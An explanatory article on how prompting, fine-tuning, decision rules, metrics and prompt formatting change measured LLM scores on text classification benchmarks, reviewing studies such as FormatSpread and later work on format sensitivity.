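# How Prompting and Fine-Tuning Choices Change Measured LLM Performance on Text Classification Benchmarks

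## How a text classification score is produced

Text classification means assigning a text to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter uses two classes, while a system that sorts news by topic may use dozens. Researchers measure how well a program does this with a benchmark, which consists of texts that human annotators have labelled and a rule for scoring the program's agreement with those labels. Many of the programs now being tested are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

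An LLM outputs probabilities for the next token, so classifying a text with one requires a procedure for getting a label, called the elicitation method. It includes the prompt (the input text), any examples in the prompt, any reasoning the model writes before answering, any further training, and the decision rule that converts the output into a label. Two teams can test the same model on the same texts and publish different scores because they used different elicitation methods.

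Before 2020, researchers had fewer choices to make. They usually took a model already trained on general text and fine-tuned it, which means they continued training its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, on labelled examples of the task. For classification, they typically used an encoder such as BERT, which builds a representation of a text by processing it in both directions at once. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, is a decoder, which processes text from left to right and generates more. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that GPT-3 could perform a task from an instruction and a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. It matched fine-tuned models on some tasks but was well behind them on others.

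Prompting still performs about as well as fine-tuning on some tasks. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (Proboszcz and Cichosz, 2026) tested small and mid-size LLMs on 15 sets of medical abstracts, measuring how well each method ranked relevant articles above the rest. On a scale with a maximum of 1, prompts with examples averaged nearly 0.5 and fine-tuned encoders averaged 0.5. A well-tuned random forest, an older method that needs far less compute, reached 0.55. None of the LLMs was close to the strongest available in 2026, so the result is little evidence of how well prompting can perform at its best.

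### One review and three sets of data

An invented film review reads, "Slow to start, but the last hour is a joy." An annotator has labelled it positive, and the only other class is negative. The review belongs to a benchmark whose makers split it into three parts. The training set supplies examples to learn from, the validation set (or development set) is used to choose settings, and the test set is used to compute the final score. The test set's labels should play no part in any earlier decision. The review is in the test set.

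The data split also matters for prompting, even though prompting doesn't train the model. Brown and colleagues usually drew the examples in GPT-3's prompts at random from the training set. When a benchmark had both development and test sets, they tried several numbers of examples on the development set and used the best one on the test set. For most benchmarks with private test labels, they reported development-set scores instead. Such a score is a little high if the same data was also used to choose the settings.

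Choosing a prompt can require labelled data even when the prompt contains no examples. Proboszcz and Cichosz wrote six such prompts, scored them all against the experts' decisions, and used the two best in their next experiment on the same abstracts. A fair count of the labels the method used has to include those decisions, even though no weights changed.

### Five routes to a label

In zero-shot prompting, the prompt contains only an instruction and the review. *Structured Prompting* (Hao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) used a template for film reviews that amounts to "Sentence: [the review]. Sentiment:", after which the model's next word should be Positive or Negative. These label words are also a choice, and Brown and colleagues preferred meaningful ones, such as True and False, to 0 and 1. Even a template's spacing and capitalization can change the score.

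In **few-shot prompting**, the prompt also contains demonstrations, which are other reviews with their correct labels. The field still uses the terms Brown and colleagues set. *Zero-shot* means an instruction alone, *one-shot* means an instruction and one demonstration, and *few-shot* means as many demonstrations as fit in the model's context window, the maximum length of its input. GPT-3's window was 2,048 tokens, which typically held 10 to 100 demonstrations. They kept one-shot separate because people often brief human workers with an instruction and a single demonstration. Adapting to a task through demonstrations, without changing the model's weights, is called in-context learning.

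Adding demonstrations to the prompt can change a score greatly. Hao and colleagues ran a decoder with 13 billion weights on SST-2, a two-class benchmark of film-review sentences. It scored 64.7% zero-shot and 93.8% with 102 demonstrations, averaged over six random seeds. Demonstrations also show the model which words to answer with and in what form, and a model can lose many points just because it lacks that information, so the gain does not show that the model learned what sentiment is from 102 sentences.

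In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before giving a label. For a sentence that includes "slow" and ends with "a joy", it might write that "slow" is a complaint, that "a joy" is praise and that the sentence ends on the praise, and then give its label. Proboszcz and Cichosz also describe a version with two requests, in which the model first lists the relevant phrases and then classifies the text. Either way, the first token of the output is no longer the label, which limits the decision rules that can be used afterward.

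In **fine-tuning to generate the label**, the researcher puts every training review into the template and adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the correct label word. Training minimizes −log P(correct label | prompt), averaged over the training examples. At test time, the model receives the same template with the label left blank.

Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many researchers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A single weight matrix *W* may have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves *W* fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* (4,096 by 8) and *A* (8 by 4,096), so the model computes with *W* + *BA*. Training changes only *B* and *A*, which together hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as *W*. The inner dimension, 8 here, is called the rank. A higher rank allows a wider range of changes to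 the model but requires training more numbers.

A model can be fine-tuned with a classification head, a small trained layer on top of the model that maps its internal representation of the review to one score per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. This method is standard for encoders and also works on decoders. A head uses no label words, and its output is always one of the allowed classes. However, a new head contains no information about what "positive" means, so the connection between representation and class has to come entirely from the training examples.

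### Option scoring

With the first four routes the model produces language, and a decision rule must extract the label. Option scoring looks only at the allowed labels and picks the one to which the model gives the highest probability:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} P(y \mid \text{prompt})$$

Here $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of allowed labels. If, after the film review, the model gives Positive a probability of 0.50 and Negative 0.10, with the remaining 0.40 spread over other words, the rule returns Positive.

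The probabilities can also serve as a graded score. Proboszcz and Cichosz added up the probabilities of all the first tokens that could begin each answer, ignoring capitalization, and rescaled the totals to sum to 1. A user who most wants to avoid missing relevant articles can then lower the threshold for "relevant". These scores ranked articles better than one-word answers, JSON answers or ratings from 0 to 5 that the model wrote. Part of the advantage over yes-or-no answers arises because those answers cannot rank one "yes" above another.

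When a label has several tokens, its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. In practice, evaluators add the logarithms of these probabilities. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains that this tends to favour short labels, because every further token lowers the sum. Researchers therefore normalize the sum, using different methods.

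Suppose the film benchmark had a finer scale, with both "positive" and "very positive" as labels. Suppose also that, given a review, the model assigns a probability of 0.20 to "positive", 0.30 to "very", and 0.50 to "positive" after "very", so "very positive" gets 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15. With the review removed from the prompt, suppose "positive" gets 0.25 and "very positive" gets 0.05.

| Rule | "positive" | "very positive" | Label chosen |
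|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-probabilities | −1.61 | −1.90 | positive |
| Sum divided by number of tokens | −1.61 | −0.95 | very positive |
| Sum divided by number of characters | −0.20 | −0.15 | very positive |
| Sum minus the label's log-probability without the review | −0.22 | 1.10 | very positive |

The last rule, mutual-information normalization, measures how much the review raises the probability of a label, which may be likely even without the review. Brown and colleagues normalized by the number of tokens for most tasks, but used a version of mutual-information normalization for three question-answering benchmarks because it did better on the development set.

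There is no agreement on the best rule. The case for characters or bytes, which Biderman and colleagues present, is that the score then does not depend on how a particular model cuts text into tokens. The evaluation standard *OLMES* (2024) rejects this argument: normalization only ranks the answers of one model among themselves, and within one model the tokens are fixed. It also points to an awkward side effect for labels like yes and no. If a model gives "no" 0.55 and "yes" 0.45, dividing by characters yields −0.30 for "no" and −0.27 for "yes", and the less probable answer wins because it has a letter more. (Positive and negative happen to have eight letters each.)

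The simplest solution is to use one-token labels, as Hao and colleagues did, or to list the options in the prompt with letters and score only the letters. But scoring letters requires a model that can match each letter to its option. Biderman and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX-20B, an early open model, on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The model's knowledge was the same in both runs, but its accuracy was 72.4% when they scored the text of each answer and 26.5%, about what guessing yields, when they scored the letters.

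Such choices can change models' rankings as well as their scores. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found that small changes to the format or the scoring moved some models by up to eight places. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) ranked six small Norwegian models under two plausible setups and got largely reversed orders (a rank correlation of −0.6, where −1 is an exact reversal). The setups differed in normalization, the use of letters, the metric and the averaging, so the reversal can't be attributed to any single choice. Both studies used mostly question-answering tasks, but the same operation is used to label a film review.

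Another weakness of option scoring is that it always returns an answer, even when the model was about to write something else. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that quoted a multiple-choice question and then asked how many of 100 readers would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the allowed replies. In one example, the model Qwen3-4B put practically all its probability on "A", the answer to the quoted question. Option scoring compared only the five allowed numbers, which together held a probability of about five trillionths. Across three Qwen3 models, the resulting forecasts were no better than chance.

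When the researchers started the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the forecasts became somewhat informative, and their score rose from 0.49 to 0.62 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. Guo and colleagues recommend checking how much probability falls on the first tokens of the allowed options. A low figure is only a warning, because in another of their tests very small probabilities still ranked answers well once rescaled. With the film review, the problem usually arises when a chat model is about to begin its reply with "This review is…" rather than a label.

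### Answer parsing

The alternative is to let the model generate text and then extract the label from it. This is often the only option because many commercial services do not disclose token probabilities. When Proboszcz and Cichosz did their study, GPT-4.1 was the latest OpenAI series with token probabilities available through the company's API.

A parser is usually a short list of text patterns. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) gives its rules in full: the parser converts the output to lower case, strips the punctuation, and looks for a label at the very beginning or end. If it finds none there, it looks for one in quotation marks or asterisks. For the film review, rules like these would find the label in "Positive." and "The answer is positive". "The reviewer loved it" is also a correct answer, but it would count as wrong because it doesn't contain the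 label. The rules would also misclassify "I would not call this positive" as positive.

How often this happens depends on the model. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) had people label several chat models' replies to survey questions and found that simple string matching recovered the intended choice in only 55% of cases. A small LLM that they fine-tuned for the task recovered it in 99%. On MMLU, they also compared reading the answer from the generated text with scoring the options by first-token probability. For Llama2-7b-Chat, the two methods disagreed on 51.4% of questions, and accuracy was 41.0% from the text and 34.9% from the probabilities. For the larger Mixtral 8x7b, they disagreed on 9.0%, and the accuracies were nearly equal. These are old models, and newer ones follow format instructions better, but the Qwen3 results show that a gap remains in some cases.

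Some answers can't be read by any parser. Proboszcz and Cichosz quote one that ends "I'd say: Maybe." They assigned such cases to the larger class, which was harmless because at most 0.03% of answers were affected. The policy matters when more answers are unreadable. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are unreadable, 765 of the other 900 are right, and the larger class makes up 90% of the unreadable cases. Accuracy is 76.5% if unreadable answers count as errors, 85.0% if they are dropped, and 85.5% if they are assigned to the larger class. *TIPS* (2026) counts them as errors, includes unfinished reasoning among them, and reports their number separately. This is the most informative of these policies because it lets readers distinguish a model that misclassifies reviews from one that fails to follow the answer format.

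### Accuracy and macro-F1

Once every test review has a predicted label, a metric summarizes the predictions as one number. Accuracy, the share of predictions that match the annotators' labels, is easy to understand but misleading when one class dominates.

Take a test set of 1,000 reviews, 900 positive and 100 negative, and a classifier that answers "positive" every time. Its accuracy is 90%. Macro-F1 exposes it. For each class, precision is the share of the classifier's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall is the share of the class's true members that it finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

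$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, so a class of 100 reviews counts as much as a class of 900. If 900 reviews are positive and 100 are negative, a classifier that labels every review positive has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 1 on the positive class, which gives an F1 of 0.947. It identifies none of the negative reviews, so its F1 on that class is 0 and its macro-F1 is 0.474.

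A classifier that gets 80% of each class right has an accuracy of 80%. Its F1 is 0.878 on the positive class and 0.444 on the negative class, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.661. It therefore ranks below the other classifier on accuracy but above it on macro-F1. Real datasets can be even more imbalanced. In one of the 15 datasets that Proboszcz and Cichosz used, only 2.2% of the abstracts were relevant, so a program that rejected every abstract would score 97.8% accuracy.

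### Comparing two methods on the same items

Suppose a fine-tuned model (method A) scores 86% on 1,000 test reviews and a few-shot prompt (method B) scores 84%. Whether the 2-point difference is meaningful depends on how often the methods disagree. Because both classified the same reviews, their answers can be compared on each one. Suppose both are right on 800 reviews, both are wrong on 100, only A is right on 60, and only B is right on 40.

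McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, uses only the last two numbers. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) credits Thomas Dietterich with showing in 1998 that it suits classifiers better than a test of the difference between two proportions, and *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes it as the standard choice for paired data. With *b* the number of items that only A gets right and *c* the number that only B gets right, the statistic is

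$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(60-40)^2}{100} = 4$$

If the methods were equally accurate, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other. The probability of a value of 4 or more would then be about 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Many researchers apply a continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) does so when it compares two scoring methods for the same model. The correction lowers the statistic from 4 to 19²/100 = 3.61 and raises the probability to about 0.057, just over the threshold. An exact calculation, which treats the 100 disagreements as tosses of a fair coin, also gives 0.057. A lead of 2 points on 1,000 items is therefore borderline evidence, and the conclusion should not depend on which version of the formula a software package uses.

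The result depends heavily on A and B being tested on the same reviews. Had they scored 86% and 84% on two separate sets of 1,000 reviews, the corresponding probability would be about 0.21. The result depends just as much on how often A and B disagree. If only A were right on 160 reviews and only B on 140, the lead would still be 2 points, but the uncorrected test would give about 0.25. Published tables of accuracies rarely include these counts, so a reader usually cannot run the test without the predictions for each item. McNemar's test compares right and wrong answers, so it applies to accuracy. A difference in macro-F1 needs another method, such as repeatedly resampling the test items.

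## The FormatSpread experiment on prompt formatting and the dispute over its cause

A 2-point lead means little if changing the prompt's punctuation can move either score by more than that. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They varied only the prompt format (separators, spacing, capitalization and option numbering) and kept the wording, demonstrations and test texts the same. Scores moved a lot on many tasks, and researchers have since argued about how much of the movement comes from the model rather than the decision rule.

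### A grammar of equivalent formats

For the film review, one researcher might write "Review: [text]" with "Sentiment:" on the next line, while another might write "REVIEW - [text]" and "SENTIMENT -". Sclar and colleagues wrote a grammar, a set of rules for building prompts from parts, to produce such variants systematically. The basic part is a field, which consists of a descriptor such as "Review", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. Another string, such as a comma or a line break, joins the fields. When a task lists options, the grammar also varies their numbering (A, 1 or I) and the brackets around it.

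Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and descriptors. "Review" may become "REVIEW" but not "Text", since a synonym might change the meaning. Other rules exclude layouts that people rarely write, such as a line break after every descriptor when the fields share a line. If the options change from A and B to I and II, the instruction changes to match.

Each finished prompt contained the task's instruction, one or five demonstrations in the chosen format, and the text to classify. For a set of equivalent formats $p_1, \dots, p_n$, a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and a metric $m$ (here accuracy), the spread is the difference between the best and the worst score:

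$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i, \mathcal{D}) - \min_i m(p_i, \mathcal{D})$$

In one task, the model reads a short passage and decides whether the stereotype in it concerns gender, profession, race or religion. Sclar and colleagues gave this task to LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion weights, in two formats that differ by two colons. They scored the model both with option scoring and with prefix matching, a strict form of answer parsing that checks whether the generated text begins with the correct label.

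| Format | Option scoring | Prefix matching |
|---|---|---|
| `passage:[text]`, new line, `answer:[label]` | 4.3% | 61.2% |
| `passage [text]`, new line, `answer [label]` | 82.6% | 33.2% |

Removing the colons raised accuracy by 78 points with option scoring but lowered it by 28 points with prefix matching. Guessing among four classes would give about 25%, so a score of 4.3% means the model systematically chose wrong labels, as it would if it gave one rare class nearly every time. The text it generated in that format was right 61% of the time, so it could still do the task.

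### Searching for the best and worst format

Measuring the spread exactly means testing every format on every text. With 320 formats and 1,000 texts, that takes 320,000 model runs for a single task. A search that improves the format one small change at a time would need fewer runs, but Sclar and colleagues found that accuracy does not change predictably enough to guide it. They took sequences of three formats, each one change away from the last, and checked whether accuracy rose or fell steadily along the sequence. It did so in about 33% of cases, the same as for a random order.

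They therefore treated the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must decide which of many slot machines with unknown payouts to play next. They used Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution over each format's accuracy. In every round, the algorithm draws one random value from each distribution, picks the format with the highest draw, tests it on a small batch of new texts and updates that format's distribution with the result. Promising formats get most of the tests, but the algorithm still occasionally tests uncertain ones.

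The distributions are Beta distributions, which suit a count of right and wrong answers. If the task's original format scores 60%, every format starts at Beta(7.5, 5), which has a mean of 0.60. If a format then gets 15 of 20 texts right, its distribution becomes Beta(22.5, 10), with a mean of 0.69. The algorithm uses the first half of its budget to find the best format and the second half to find the worst, keeping the results from the first half.

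With 320 formats and a budget of 51,200 evaluations, Thompson sampling came within 1 point of the true spread. Dividing the same budget evenly among the formats came within 4 points. The method needs no access to the model's weights, so it also works on commercial models.

### Spreads and reversed rankings

Sclar and colleagues applied FormatSpread to 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of more than 1,600 language tasks with written instructions. The model classifies a text in 34 of the tasks and chooses from a list of options in the other 19. With 10 random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points across models and numbers of demonstrations. A fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every setting with LLaMA-2 models, and the largest spread for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points. Larger models, more demonstrations and instruction tuning (training a model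 to follow instructions) did not remove the effect.

A spread always contains some noise, because the highest and lowest scores partly reflect luck. Suppose that ten formats were equally good, but that for any two of them, one was right and the other wrong on 20% of 1,000 texts. The best would still beat the worst by about 3 points on average. Noise of this size could explain part of a 7.5-point median spread, but very little of a 76-point spread. Testing more than ten formats can only widen the spread. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 to 20 formats would add at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks.

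They then searched 320 formats for two models that were expensive to run. LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points with one demonstration. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.2, at an average cost of under $10 per task. OpenAI did not provide full token probabilities for GPT-3.5, so the researchers scored it with prefix matching. In their other tests, prefix matching produced larger spreads than option scoring, so the scoring method probably doesn't explain GPT-3.5's smaller median.

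Changing the prompt format can reverse which of two models scores higher, and this matters more than the spreads to anyone comparing models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the probability that the other led by at least 2 points in a different format was 0.141. For LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B, an open model of the same size, the probability was 0.140. Both leads were statistically significant by McNemar's test in 76% of the reversals for the first pair and 47% for the second. In those cases, a researcher could have published either ranking with a significance test to support it, because the test accounts for the choice of texts but not the choice of format.

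A comparison that uses one fixed format for all models can still be unfair, because a format that suits one model may not suit another. When one format beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also beat it on LLaMA-2-13B 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of scores over a sample of formats, except for people building a system around one model, who only need a format that works.

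### The case against the scoring

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* already contained evidence that the decision rule caused part of the sensitivity to formatting. With prefix matching, the median spread was between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. The Falcon models' accuracy in a given format correlated at 0.93 or more with the share of replies that were valid labels, so their low accuracy in some formats mostly reflected a failure to answer with a label.

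Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, went further, arguing that much of the reported sensitivity is an artifact of option scoring and rigid parsing. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The benchmarks were three multiple-choice science tests and three sets of questions with free-form answers. They used GPT-4o to help produce 12 prompt templates for each benchmark, which varied in wording, in whether options were labeled with letters or numbers, and in how they asked for the answer. The templates therefore varied in more than what Sclar and colleagues call format.

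Hua and colleagues scored the answers twice. For the multiple-choice tests, the conventional method was option scoring, which they could apply only to the open models. The alternative was an LLM judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash received the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the reply matched. The largest contrast came from Gemma-2, Google's 9-billion-weight open model, on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. With option scoring its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge it averaged 90.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave almost the same figures. (Hua and colleagues also state that the judged scores covered a range of 17 points. That must be a mistake, since 12 scores that far apart would have a standard deviation of at least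 3.5.)

Rankings were also steadier with the judge. With option scoring, changing the options from letters to numbers completely reversed the order of the four open models on ARC-Challenge. For those models, the average rank correlation between two templates, where 1 means the same order, rose from 0.30 with option scoring to 0.92 with the judge. On GPQA Diamond, a much harder set of graduate-level science questions, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Hua and colleagues also report 0.90 for GPQA Diamond with all seven models, but that set includes stronger commercial models, and models that differ widely in ability are easier to rank consistently.

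The experiment changes both how answers are scored and whether the model writes a reply. With option scoring the model writes nothing, while for the LLM judge it writes a full reply, which may itself make its answers better or more stable. Hua and colleagues do not report how an ordinary parser would have scored the same replies on the multiple-choice tests. Their best evidence about parsing comes from MATH, a set of competition problems, where a parser that recognized equivalent mathematical expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's (0.96 for both). An LLM judge is therefore not essential if the parser is good enough.

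The judge could also have hidden real differences by being lenient, so Hua and colleagues asked people to check its verdicts. Annotators marked one model's replies to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates, and their majority verdicts closely matched the judge's. For many questions, though, whether the reply was right varied across templates. The 12 replies were all right or all wrong for 86% of the questions on ARC-Challenge, but for only 52% on GPQA Diamond. Average accuracy can stay the same despite such changes if about as many replies go from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

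### Typos, quotation marks and paraphrases

A large study, *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), points the other way. The researchers changed the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks in ways that should not affect the correct answer, and tested eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They report that these changes lowered a model's average performance by up to about 21% and accounted for up to half of the variance in its results. How far these findings apply to prompt formats depends on which changes were responsible.

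Romanou and colleagues sort the alterations into four groups: changes to words, padding around the prompt, added material such as a persona, and paraphrases. They summarize each group by the drop from the original score to the group's lowest score. This measure is biased upward because the lowest of several noisy scores would usually fall below the original even if no alteration had any real effect. The bias is likely larger for word changes, which include six alterations, than for the other groups, which have three each. Scores for single alterations avoid this problem, so the table gives the accuracy lost to four of them, in percentage points, averaged over the six benchmarks with no demonstrations in the prompt. A negative number is a gain.

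| Model | Original accuracy | Typos | Quotation marks | Line breaks | Free paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 4.3 | 1.9 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
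| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 8.1 | −2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5 | 9.3 | 21.6 | 3.3 | −3.2 |

Every model lost at least 4 points to typos, and every model except GPT-5 lost less than 1 point to paraphrases. GPT-5 lost twice as much to typos as to paraphrases. But the typos were severe, since the default settings gave each word a 50% chance of getting one. Romanou and colleagues checked that the questions remained answerable, and an LLM judge found that only 5 of 2,400 altered questions had lost crucial information. Still, doing worse on badly misspelled text is a different weakness from doing worse when a colon is removed.

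Padding, which put five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt, comes closest to a change of format. The two commercial models lost less than 2 points to any of these, and the open models often lost much more. The 21-point headline figure is the loss from quotation marks on Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model in the study. Part of that loss may come from the scoring, because models had to put their choice inside an answer tag and the parser read only what was in the tag. When the prompt contained demonstrations and quotation marks, Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.7%, well below what guessing would yield, most likely because many replies had no readable answer, the type of failure Hua and colleagues describe.

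To separate hard questions from unstable answers, Romanou and colleagues split the variance of a model's results into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]$$

Here $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ is the question and $P$ is the version of the prompt. The first term measures how much questions differ in difficulty. The second measures how often the answer to the same question changes between right and wrong. This second term made up roughly half of the total for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

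The second term also includes sampling noise, because each model answered each version only once. If a model has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly whatever the prompt looks like, its results on that question have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the formula counts all of it as an effect of the prompt. Romanou and colleagues therefore call their figure an upper bound. Running the unaltered prompt several times would have shown how far below the bound the true value lies.

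A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This count includes any swap between adjacent models, and several models had similar scores to begin with, so the rank correlations are more informative. With no demonstrations, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.63 for line breaks and 0.67 for quotation marks, compared with 0.82 for typos and 0.89 for free paraphrases. Typos left the order mostly intact because they lowered every model's score by similar amounts, while padding lowered some models' scores far more than others.

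### Stable averages and unstable answers

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, reports much more stable accuracy. Ku gave 1,037 multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, to eight models that reason before answering. The first prompt simply asked for the answer, the second described the model as an expert instructor and prescribed a method, and the third demanded only a letter. No model's accuracy differed significantly across the three prompts.

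A difference can be non-significant simply because there is too little data, so Ku also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a difference of 2 points or more in either direction. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed all nine of their tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 passed eight, Kimi K2 Thinking passed five, and QwQ-32B passed four. Two small models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, passed none, although their scores changed by less than 2 points from prompt to prompt. At around 60% accuracy, many individual answers can change, so 1,037 questions are too few to rule out a 2-point difference.

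GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 scored about 98% or higher with every prompt, which left little room for the choice of prompt to change their scores. GPT-5 made about 12 errors with the plain prompt, so another prompt would have had to nearly triple that number to lower the score by 2 points. Ku's prompts also differed in content rather than punctuation. The results are consistent with the small effect of paraphrases on Claude Opus 4.5 in *Brittlebench*, but they cannot show that format has no effect on strong models in harder tasks.

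The two sides' data agree more than their conclusions do. Sclar and colleagues and Hua and colleagues both found that a strict or badly matched decision rule makes a model look more sensitive than it is. When the scoring recognized their answers, the stronger models' average scores changed little across rewordings of the prompt, with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning the main exception. Individual answers changed much more than averages did, even in the results that Hua and colleagues present as evidence of stability. Models with similar scores could also change places. On GPQA Diamond, rankings of the four open models based on judged answers correlated at only 0.50 from one template to another. On either account, a lead of a point or two in a single format is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

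### Format tests on text classification

Hua, Romanou and Ku relied mainly on question answering, so their findings may not fully apply to classification. Each science question has its own answer options, and the model usually needs some knowledge to choose among them. In classification, the same few labels apply to every text, so a general preference for one label can affect results across the whole test set.

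*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) repeated the FormatSpread setup with eight newer open models of 1 to 9 billion weights, on 52 tasks from the same family of datasets, 33 of them classification. Each prompt had two demonstrations in the same format as the text to classify. The paper compared option scoring with an exact match on the generated text. Every model was less stable when it generated its answer. The standard deviation across formats, averaged over tasks, was 1.5 to 4.5 points with option scoring and 5.5 to 16 points with generation.

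The effect therefore persisted in newer models, even with the more stable rule. Llama-3.1-8B had a standard deviation of 3 points, which typically means the best of ten formats scores about 9 points above the worst. That is close to the median spread Sclar and colleagues had found two years earlier.

The results also complicate the case against option scoring. For the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 model, Seleznyov and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.5 points with option scoring and 16 with generation. Hua and colleagues had found 28 points with option scoring for a model of the same family and size, on one benchmark. The demonstrations are a likely reason for the difference. When a prompt has shown two texts, each followed directly by its label, the next token will probably be a label too, so the probabilities of the labels are informative. Templates that request the answer in different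 ways may lead the model to begin its reply with something else.

Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, measured those probabilities directly. They used three ordinary classification benchmarks: SST-2 (film-review sentences), AG News (four news topics) and ISEAR (seven emotions). For each, they collected ten minimal prompts, which neither stated the task nor listed the labels, and ten that did both. The prompts differ in wording as well as format. With the minimal prompts, Llama-3.1-8B gave the label words probabilities between about 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹, so option scoring was picking the largest of several numbers that were all practically zero.

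Across prompts for that model, label probabilities and accuracy had a correlation of 0.76. For two other Llama models, the correlations were 0.53 and 0.34, partly because these models sometimes classified well even when the label probabilities were tiny. Stating the task and the labels usually helped, though on AG News it lowered accuracy for every model. Adding two demonstrations per class improved accuracy and stability most consistently.

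Pecher and colleagues conclude that incomplete prompts cause much of the sensitivity that others have reported. This explanation is plausible for studies that used minimal prompts, but it does not explain the FormatSpread results. Sclar and colleagues' prompts contained a full instruction and at least one demonstration, and the spreads remained large with five demonstrations.

If part of the sensitivity is in the model, training might remove it. Seleznyov and colleagues fine-tuned their models with LoRA on labelled examples in many different formats. Accuracy rose well above that of prompting, but compared with prompting with two demonstrations, the spread was significantly smaller on only one of the eight models and larger on another. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, tried broader training on four models with up to 8 billion weights. They used 48 datasets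 with several prompt templates each, then tested the models on 11 datasets from other kinds of task, most of them with a closed set of labels.

The simplest method, using one template per training batch, generally worked as well as two methods that add a penalty for inconsistency. On Llama-3.2-1B, it raised the score with the worst template from 0.21 to 0.36 on Rouge-L, which measures the overlap between the generated and expected text on a scale from 0 to 1. Mixing templates of the same example in a single batch worked less well, because different templates pushed more than half of the model's weights in opposite directions. After every method tested, a performance gap of 40 to 57% remained between the best and worst templates. The templates changed wording and structure as well as punctuation, and Rouge-L penalizes correct answers that use unexpected words, so the gap does not measure format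 sensitivity alone.

Batch calibration took the least compute of the remedies Seleznyov and colleagues tested, and it worked better against format changes than LoRA did. It is a form of label-bias correction, which adjusts a model's label probabilities to remove its preference for some labels regardless of the text. The method averages the model's log-probability for each label over a batch of test texts and subtracts that average before choosing a label. If a format raises the probability of "positive" on every review, the subtraction removes that increase. The method needs no labeled examples, but it needs a batch of texts and access to the probabilities. It significantly reduced the spread on six of the eight models and raised average accuracy on all eight.

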